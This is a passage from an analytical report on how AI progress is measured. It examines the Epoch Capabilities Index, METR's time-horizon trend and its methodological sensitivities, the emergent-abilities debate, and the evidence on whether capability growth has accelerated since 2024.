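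Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, went further and argued that no existing measure of AI capability has a good vertical axis. A measurement relies on two connections, one between the score and the trait that the test measures, and one between that trait and what people care about. If one student gets six out of ten in a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not 50% better. Both connections can be rough if the aim is only to rank the students, but they must be almost exact to compare the sizes of gaps.

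Running meets this standard, because someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres really is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Football doesn't, because a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football, even though we can measure their speed precisely.

Lewis compared the ECI to IQ. Test makers traditionally rank people by their raw scores and then fit the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A rise from 100 to 115 takes someone from the 50th percentile to the 84th, while a rise from 130 to 145 takes them from about the 98th to the 99.9th. The two steps are equal because the test makers defined them that way, and no experiment has found that they represent the same increase in intelligence. IQ can still help predict who will do better in school, because that doesn't require equal steps.

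Elo ratings, which rank chess players, have a better claim to equal steps. The chance that player A beats player B, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((*B*'s rating − *A*'s rating) / 400))

Apart from the units, the Elo formula used for chess ratings is the ECI formula with the same slope for every benchmark. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64% at any level of play. Since the aim of chess is to win, a scale based on the chance of winning measures most of what people mean by being good at chess.

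For other abilities, the odds of winning can differ greatly from the size of an advantage. In Lewis's example, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences as small as 1% will almost always hire her, but one who can detect only differences of 50% or more will often pick Bob. Alice's rating in the contest for jobs therefore depends on the employer, even though her productivity stays the same. Similarly, a model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 programming contests could be far less than 1,000 times as good at programming.

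OpenAI's models provide a rough check on whether equal ECI steps are equally impressive. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* included older data, its estimate of capability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Yet many people found the first jump more impressive. The paper suggested that the frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the second jump less noticeable, or that sparse data had made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis argued that the distances come from the statistical model's assumptions, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's impressions. Those impressions are also a poor standard because they depend on what people expected.

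In the table of five models, the last step on the exponential scale, from 20 to 55, is larger than all the progress before it. Lewis pointed out that if METR's time horizons were taken literally as a measure of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI. Anything that more than doubles gains more than it had before, so this isn't an objection to time horizons as a measure of task length, but it is a reason not to equate task length with general capability.

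### The dispute over emergent abilities

An earlier dispute concerned progress with model size instead of progress over time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how researchers scored the models.

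For example, suppose an addition problem has a ten-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 100% |

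The first row increases steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and his colleagues used measures that gave credit for partly correct sums, performance improved gradually and predictably as models got larger.

This means that a sudden rise in correct answers can happen without a sudden change in the model, and that a finer measure might have given advance warning. It doesn't make the first row the true scale. Someone adding up a bill needs the whole answer to be right, so for that purpose the jump is real.

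Later work found that the choice of metric explains some jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different stages of training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy along with two metrics that change smoothly, the probability the model gave to the right answer and the Brier score. All three started to improve only after the model's training loss, its error in predicting text, had fallen below a threshold. Rescaling can make a gradual rise look steep, but it can't explain why scores first stayed at the level of guessing. Still, the models may have been improving during that time in ways the exams couldn't detect.

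*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks on which jumps remained after the metric was changed, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. It also criticises the test that Schaeffer and his colleagues used to search for jumps in a large collection of tasks. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, their results would fall below the test's threshold for emergence, despite the final 70-point jump.

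*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that, before claiming a jump, researchers replace all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous score where possible, look at easy and hard questions separately, and vary the prompts. It also recommends looking inside the model for signs of progress that come before the visible jump. The first two checks would be just as useful for testing claims that AI progress has accelerated over time.

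### What a change of scale can't alter

Rescaling doesn't change the order of models as long as higher values stay higher. If one model scores above another on the ECI, it still does after we take logarithms or exponentials of the scores. Similarly, if one company took two years to get from the level of GPT-4 to that of GPT-5 and another took one, the second was faster over that range on every such scale. But we can't tell from the order alone whether one two-year period brought more progress than the one before it. Counting places gained in a ranking doesn't help, because a company could release one large improvement as a hundred small ones.

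Some quantities avoid the problem because their units mean something outside the test. An hour of work saved is the same amount whether it is the first or the thousandth, and so is a dollar of cost. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress for this reason. They show how much AI is worth to people, which depends on prices, products and how widely people use the models as well as on capability, so revenue could accelerate while capability grew steadily.

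Researchers can also define a scale before they see the scores. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Zhou and colleagues that lists basic capabilities in advance instead of deriving them from benchmark results. This should stop the scale from shifting whenever new benchmarks come out, but researchers still have to justify treating the steps along each capability as equal.

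A sudden change of pace is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual one. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year until it reaches 2, and by two units a year after that. On the exponential scale, the rate is 7.4 a year just before the change and 14.8 just after it, so it still doubles. This holds for any smooth rescaling, because it stretches the scale equally just below and just above the break. By contrast, a curve that bends upwards gradually can become a straight line on the right scale.

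Real data are noisy, so researchers have to estimate the two rates over months or years, and the scale may be stretched differently in each period. The evidence for acceleration is therefore stronger if several scales show a speedup at about the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that capability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and METR's time horizons also seem to have sped up that year, so a quirk in one scale couldn't explain both.

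A flaw that both scales share could make progress appear to accelerate on both. A scale made from several tests may have a kink where harder tests replace easier ones. Lewis suspects that both scales have such a kink at the level models reached in 2024, because their newer tests separate models more finely than the older ones did.

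## How do METR's choices shape its time-horizon trend?

METR's choices strongly affect the length of each model's time horizon but have less effect on how fast horizons grow. A choice that doubles every model's horizon moves the whole trend line up without making it steeper. A choice changes the doubling time only if it affects early and late models differently, and several do. The growth since 2019 is too large for any of them to explain, but the apparent speed-up after 2023 is much more sensitive to them.

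### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names. One eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies. METR paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and timed their attempts. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure.

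For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), β sets how steeply success falls with task length, and σ is the logistic function. If β is 1, the odds of success are *h*/*t*, so a model with a one-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one.

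Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together.

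### Two task suites and three start dates

In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The table shows the doubling time in days on both suites for three start dates. Both figures in the top row use the original suite for models from before 2023.

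| Models included | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The doubling time is shorter for later start dates. Most of the AI models are the same in both columns, so the difference between the columns comes almost entirely from the tasks. On version 1.1, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. GPT-4 is in the middle of the full series, so lowering its horizon and raising those at the end bends the trend upwards, which means some of the apparent acceleration comes from the new tasks.

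The bend could still be real. METR considers the new suite better, and the old one may have hidden an acceleration. But METR had no strict rule for choosing the new tasks, and it thinks these probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Estimates from short periods are also unstable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By January 2026, with a few more models, the original suite gave a doubling time of 109 days for the whole period since 2024, shorter than either earlier estimate.

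On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Growth seems almost twice as fast as the original seven-month doubling time implied, but slower than the 89 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2024. Neither comparison isolates a change in the pace of AI progress, because the tasks and the models differ.

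METR's changes to its tasks also make forecasts hard to check. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the record time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In March, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 27 hours reported in November is close to her original guess, but because METR had changed the tasks, we can't tell whether that guess was right or, as she said in March, too conservative.

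### Software and other kinds of work

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that other domains show similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon of "12 hours" therefore means little unless we know the kind of task.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a separate set of machine-learning tasks, which changed the level of the trend much more than its slope. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. It finds a doubling time of 4.8 months from June 2023 to February 2026, close to the 131 days (4.3 months) that METR's version 1.1 gives for models since 2023.

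The slope did change on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing test SWE-bench. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days there, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect the difference comes from SWE-bench's time estimates, which are for an engineer who already knows the code. For the easiest bugs, these estimates were much shorter than the times METR's contractors needed.

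Suppose an easy bug takes such an engineer 5 minutes and a contractor 30, while a hard one takes the engineer four hours and the contractor five. If a model's horizon moves from the easy bug to the hard one, it grows 48-fold when measured by the engineer's times but only tenfold when measured by the contractor's.

Most of METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves. This is good evidence that tidiness raises models' scores without steepening the trend, though only within a suite where a program can score every answer.

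Beyond that suite, the trend is much less certain. Companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Such tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so METR may be measuring the kind of work on which AI improves fastest.

The November update added tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models did improve at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. But two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends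 on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Whose hours are they?

METR's timed participants had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they were new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues tested tasks from METR's own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times.

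If maintainers were always ten times as fast, using their times would cut every horizon to a tenth. At seven months per doubling, models would reach each horizon almost two years later, but the slope of the trend would stay the same. As the SWE-bench example shows, the slope changes if maintainers' advantage from knowing the code is greater on short tasks than on long ones.

METR's task times leave out failed human attempts, which made up 272 of the 558 original attempts on the two sets that contain the longer tasks. If someone gives up after ten hours, those hours don't count towards the task's length, even though they are evidence that the task is hard. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failures into account raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

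ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger participants attempted the harder tasks. If an expert takes eight hours on a task that would take METR's usual participants 16, a model that completes such tasks half the time gets a horizon that is one doubling too short. Since only recent models succeed at long tasks, this would make the trend look slower than it is.

### Too few long tasks

The estimates for the newest models are the least certain, and any claim about a recent change of pace depends on them. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

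*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) tested how much other reasonable assumptions would change the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate already had a wide confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Using other curves lowered the estimate by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut it by 40%, to just over seven hours. METR thinks this is because the model is good at a few optimisation tasks in that group, which would mean that a handful of tasks can change the estimate considerably. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, which makes leaked answers a less likely explanation.

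Errors in the human times probably also inflate METR's time-horizon estimates. METR estimates that 80% of its expert guesses are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, just as the highest score on a noisy test probably involved some luck. METR's rough correction lowered the Opus 4.6 estimate by about 36% but had little effect on estimates for models before Opus 4.5, so it would make the trend less steep.

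When METR applied this correction and used only the private tasks, several kinds of curve gave time horizons of between 5 and 6 hours. The table shows how such changes would affect the doubling time, calculated from only three models: GPT-2 (February 2019), GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). GPT-2's horizon is 2 seconds throughout.

| Horizons used | Doubling time, GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Doubling time, GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 |
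|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 at 4 minutes, Opus 4.6 at 12 hours | 7.1 months | 4.7 months |
| GPT-4 at 4 minutes, Opus 4.6 at 5.3 hours | 7.1 months | 5.5 months |
| GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes, Opus 4.6 at 5.3 hours | 6.7 months | 5.9 months |

The last row uses the original suite's estimate for GPT-4 and combines several choices that all reduce the speed-up. The horizon still grows about 60-fold in three years, but the speed-up after GPT-4 almost disappears. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were instead 66 hours, at the top of the interval, the doubling time after GPT-4 would be 3.5 months. A line fitted to all the models would move less, because it depends less on any single model.

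### The success rate and the models on the chart

METR could have measured horizons at 80% success instead of 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that this made horizons four to six times shorter but hardly changed the doubling time, which was 204 days instead of 207. The doubling times should be similar if β stays the same, because the formula then makes the 80% horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon.

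For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was wider. Its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, partly because the model occasionally failed very easy tasks. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability for a strong model, so fitting them flattens the whole curve. When METR counted every attempt on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 80% horizon rose to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The horizons at the two success rates can therefore show different recent growth even if the model is about equally reliable relative to its ability.

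A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each task of that length. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating attempts at the same tasks therefore adds less information than trying new ones.

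The choice of models has a large effect on the early part of the trend because it includes so few. Of the 15 record-setting models that Ge and colleagues took from METR's data, only three came out before 2023. Two of those were GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI no longer offered in their original form. METR instead tested substitutes that OpenAI described as equivalent and plotted them at the original release dates. If the substitutes were better than the originals, the chart shows too much progress before 2023 and too little afterwards.

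The recent part of the trend has gaps too. METR warns that its results aren't a complete record of the most capable models, and as of its latest update to version 1.1, it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. If a record-setting model is missing, the next one METR tests will look like a larger jump.

### The S-curve that had already turned

Ge and colleagues' S-curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July, so the curve predicts a testable ceiling of a little over three hours.

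Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, reached nearly five hours on the same suite. METR published that result two months before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, whose data stopped at a model released a few days before Opus 4.5. The result was too uncertain to refute the curve by itself, because its confidence interval started below two hours. Later results show that growth didn't start to level off in June 2025. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is well above the predicted ceiling, and the November 2026 report puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on harder tasks.

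Ge and colleagues also proposed a more detailed model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for a language model's basic ability and one for its skill at reasoning. It puts the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, when the original seven-month trend gives a time horizon of about four hours, and then levels off. Reasoning could at most double after its inflection point, so the forecast's ceiling would be below about ten hours, which was also too low.

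Their explanation of how exponential growth can arise may still be right. A series of separate advances, each with its own S-curve, can look like one exponential as long as each new advance arrives before the last one levels off. If that is what's happening, the trend will continue only while new advances keep arriving, and the chart can't show when the next one will come.

The newer models don't rule out every S-curve either. METR points out that when growth hasn't yet slowed, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A curve that levels off at 10,000 hours would fit today's results about as well as one that never levels off. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either.

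### Hours measure tasks better than ability

Because METR measures task length in hours, an employer can compare an eight-hour task with a day's wages, which a benchmark score doesn't allow. METR also requires that a task can't be trivially split up, so 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

The time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI can quickly do some work that would take people an extremely long time, but struggles with some simple spatial problems. On video-understanding tasks, METR found that human time hardly predicted the models' success. *BRIDGE* (2026) criticises METR's estimates for other domains because they rely on rules of thumb for each benchmark. It instead estimates a task's difficulty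 from the models' results, then converts that into human time.

Even on METR's software tasks, a tenfold increase in task length doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took humans longer were barely harder for AI. A small gain in ability can therefore take a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while going from 30 minutes to five hours requires a much larger gain. If METR's chart converted ability into hours this way, the time horizon would rise faster as models crossed that range, even if their ability improved steadily.

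METR's chart mostly avoids the false burst because its formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' abilities separately and found that METR's horizons matched them almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. The match was weaker when they used the flat stretch to convert abilities into hours. METR's chart is therefore close to a chart of ability labeled in hours. The straight-line assumption held well enough for tasks up to about a day, but nobody knows whether it will hold for the longer tasks that METR now needs.

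Small improvements in reliability can also produce large increases in hours. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and one mistake ruins it.

| Chance of getting each step right | 99% | 99.5% | 99.75% | 99.875% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps the model can complete half the time | 69 | 138 | 277 | 554 |

Each time the error rate halves, the length of task a model can complete doubles, even though the gains in accuracy get smaller. Ge and colleagues cite research that found this effect in language models.

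Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, even though its ability would still be finite. If a model learned to notice and correct its own mistakes, its success rate might level off above 50% instead of falling as tasks got longer. Its horizon would then be infinite, and a chart of the models leading up to it could look hyperbolic even if their reliability had improved at a steady pace.

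## Has AI progress sped up since 2024?

AI progress has probably sped up since 2024, at least in programming and mathematics. The best models have since improved about twice as fast on the ECI as they did before, and METR's time horizons have also grown faster. It is less clear whether progress has sped up in other kinds of work, and how much of the measured change comes from the benchmarks.

### Judging curves by their predictions

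The most direct test is still from April 2026, when Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four measures of capability. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index calculated from individual answers on several mathematics tests, and an index of results on WeirdML V2, the coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

A curve that can bend will usually fit past data better than a straight line, even if the bend is only noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it first fitted them to models released up to June 2024 and checked how well they predicted later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated this until it ran out of data. It had decided in advance to focus on errors over the six months after each fit. A curve whose bend comes from noise tends to do badly on this test because its predictions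 soon diverge from the data.

On the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions.

Epoch AI also repeated the comparison leaving out one model at a time, or a tenth of the days, to see whether a different curve would rank first. On each of the three measures that sped up, several other upward-bending curves did about as well as the two lines. The study is therefore good evidence that the pace rose, but it can't show whether the rise was gradual or sudden. A sudden rise would be harder to attribute to the choice of scale.

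The test also covers only one change of pace. The ECI predictions begin in mid-2024, so nearly all of them concern the period after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Curves that predicted faster growth were accurate for that period, but that doesn't show they will be accurate for the next one. Nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before any existed.

### What the study could and couldn't correct for

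More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so one of the four versions of the data from Epoch AI rises gradually between records. Using daily values also keeps a month with ten releases from counting ten times as much as a month with one.

The acceleration also appeared in the version with the main numbered releases, which guards against a different bias. A chart of record-setting models favours models that were lucky on a few benchmarks, because luck makes them more likely to set a record.

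None of the versions can correct for the delay between finishing a model and releasing it. If that delay fell from 12 months to 4 over two years, the public would see 32 months of progress in 24 months, and the pace would appear to rise by a third. This could explain part of a doubling in pace, but not all of it.

A more serious limitation is that the three measures overlap. FrontierMath, for example, counts towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. All three also lean towards programming and mathematics, where companies have deliberately tried to improve their models. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

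WeirdML V2 may be an example, because companies haven't focused their training on coding under such tight limits. But that index had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real acceleration.

The term "reasoning model" also covers several changes that happened within a few months of each other. Companies used more computing power for each answer, relied more heavily on reinforcement learning and had models write out intermediate steps. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra computing power. The ECI can't separate this from other kinds of progress because, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, its statistical model ignores price and speed.

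### A speed-up planted in simulated data

We can test whether an index detects acceleration by using simulated data where we know the answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulates models that improve steadily until a chosen date and then two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks rises in a straight line throughout. The method is given only the noisy benchmark scores from the simulation, not the true abilities or difficulties.

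The researchers estimated the abilities from the scores, as they would for real models. They then fitted two connected straight lines to the best models, using the fit to determine where the lines met. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. It detected larger accelerations only slightly sooner. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did, as might happen if one company pulled ahead.

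The method's weakness is that it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average even when the simulated progress was steady. This false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a reported one would multiply the odds of acceleration by only about 2.6 (1 / 0.38), raising a prior probability of 20% to about 40%. The researchers recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

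The simulation also suits the method well because the simulated acceleration starts on a single date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual and need other methods. The assumption that benchmark difficulty rises in a straight line probably matters less, because the method estimates each benchmark's difficulty. If benchmarks suddenly became much harder, the method could still estimate their difficulty correctly as long as enough models had intermediate scores on both old and new ones. Without such models, the estimated gap in difficulty between old and new benchmarks would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the score curve.

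On real data up to November 2025, the method put the break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. This is just below the threshold of 2, so by the researchers' rule it didn't count as a detection. They also found that extending the earlier trend from September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's models.

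The April date counts against the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration, because the first of them came out five months later. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI also found that the ECI sped up in April 2024, while METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October. The October date fits that explanation better. But neither date is exact, because so few models set records before or after it.

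### Did the benchmarks change along with the models?

People design benchmarks to test current models. Many of the benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best. The tests and the models therefore changed at about the same time, and a change in the tests could show up in an index as a change in the models. This could produce the kink that Lewis suspects in both the ECI and METR's scale.

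One possible cause of apparent acceleration is a change in the mix of skills tested. Suppose models steadily gain one unit a year in language and three in mathematics. An index made only of language tests rises by one unit a year. If mathematics tests later make up half of the index, its pace doubles to about two units a year, even though progress in neither skill has sped up.

The ECI is vulnerable to this because it treats each benchmark as a single question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect count it twice. Adding many new mathematics benchmarks therefore gives mathematics more weight, even if nobody intended that.

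The mix of benchmarks in an index can also decide which model holds the record. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On mathematics benchmarks alone, Astra scores 170, a record. On software engineering benchmarks, it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167, so an index of only those benchmarks wouldn't have shown a new record.

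The other possible cause is that newer benchmarks separate models more finely. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The ECI formula corrects for this only if its assumption of a single curve shape holds. METR combines very short and longer tasks in one suite and fits a single curve to both. If the longer tasks separate models more finely, time horizons will rise faster once models have mastered the short ones, even if ability grows steadily.

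If Lewis is right, the agreement between the two scales is weaker evidence than it seems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used about 60% of METR's models to relate capability scores to the logarithm of time horizons, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The two scales clearly measure something similar, but they would also agree if both had a kink in the same place.

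One reply is that the ECI also includes old tests. Epoch AI says it uses many of them, such as WinoGrande and the school mathematics test GSM8K, so that the series can go further back. They help to place older models, but recent models have saturated them, so they provide little information about the current pace.

Another reply is that the breaks in the two series are about six months apart. If a kink at one level of ability caused both, they should appear at the same time, when the best models pass that level. The gap is slight evidence against a shared kink, although it may be no larger than the uncertainty in the dates.

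The WeirdML V2 result is also inconclusive. Epoch AI found no acceleration, as Lewis's explanation predicts for a single test whose tasks don't change, but the companies' training priorities or the short data series could also explain this.

New benchmarks can also hide acceleration if they cover a wider range of difficulty than older ones and the index doesn't fully correct for the difference. The best evidence would come from a fixed set of tests on which models from both 2023 and 2026 get intermediate scores. Epoch AI says the main limitation of its study is the shortage of benchmarks that span enough models.

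### The index up to November 2026

In an update with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would take over three years to close at 6 points a year, but about 17 months at 14. The trend line for reasoning models also started nearly 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

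The table breaks the record into shorter periods. The last column is the gain divided by the time between the two releases.

| From | To | Months | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-mini (September 2024) | 2.8 | 6.6 | 29 |
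| o1-mini | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 10.8 | 13.4 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 10.1 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 5.0 | 11.5 | 27 |

Epoch AI starts the line for non-reasoning models with GPT-4, which it considers the first model in its standard data that was truly at the frontier. GPT-4 was so far ahead when it came out that no model clearly beat it for about a year, so starting there makes the pace of non-reasoning models look slow. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later, the record among non-reasoning models rose by 11 points. A chart that began with Claude 3 Opus would show a much smaller difference in pace between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

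When Epoch AI extended the data back to December 2021, it found a pace of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after. It warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. But the pace also roughly doubles in its analysis that starts with GPT-4, so the acceleration doesn't depend entirely on the choice of starting point.

From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, the pace hardly changed. If capability had followed a hyperbola with its end date in the next few years, the second of those two periods should have been clearly faster than the first. Up to June 2026, the ECI looks more like a single increase in pace followed by steady progress. This doesn't answer Lewis's objection, because a scale with a kink would also show a steady pace on either side of the kink.

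The last row may be the start of another acceleration. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's fitted trend predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore at the upper edge and about five months ahead of the trend.

Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI may be speeding up AI research, but they stress that Fable's score is only one data point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, added a second within days, when OpenAI's newest model roughly tied with Anthropic's. Two companies reaching the same level makes it less likely that one model just got a lucky result, but two models released in the same month can't establish a new trend.

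A model's score can also change over time. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's analysis and 169 by November. That increase is more than half as large as Fable 5.2's lead over Astra. In November, Epoch AI also switched to a new method for calculating the index. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the switch changed scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

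However, the new method has a weak point at the top of the scale, which Tim H (2026) raised in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out. In the ECI formula, a score of exactly 100% would require infinite capability, so a calculation that estimates capability from scores has to replace 100% with a slightly lower score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, using 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while using 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. The strongest models are the most likely to get perfect scores, so this choice could affect the newest part of the trend more than the rest.

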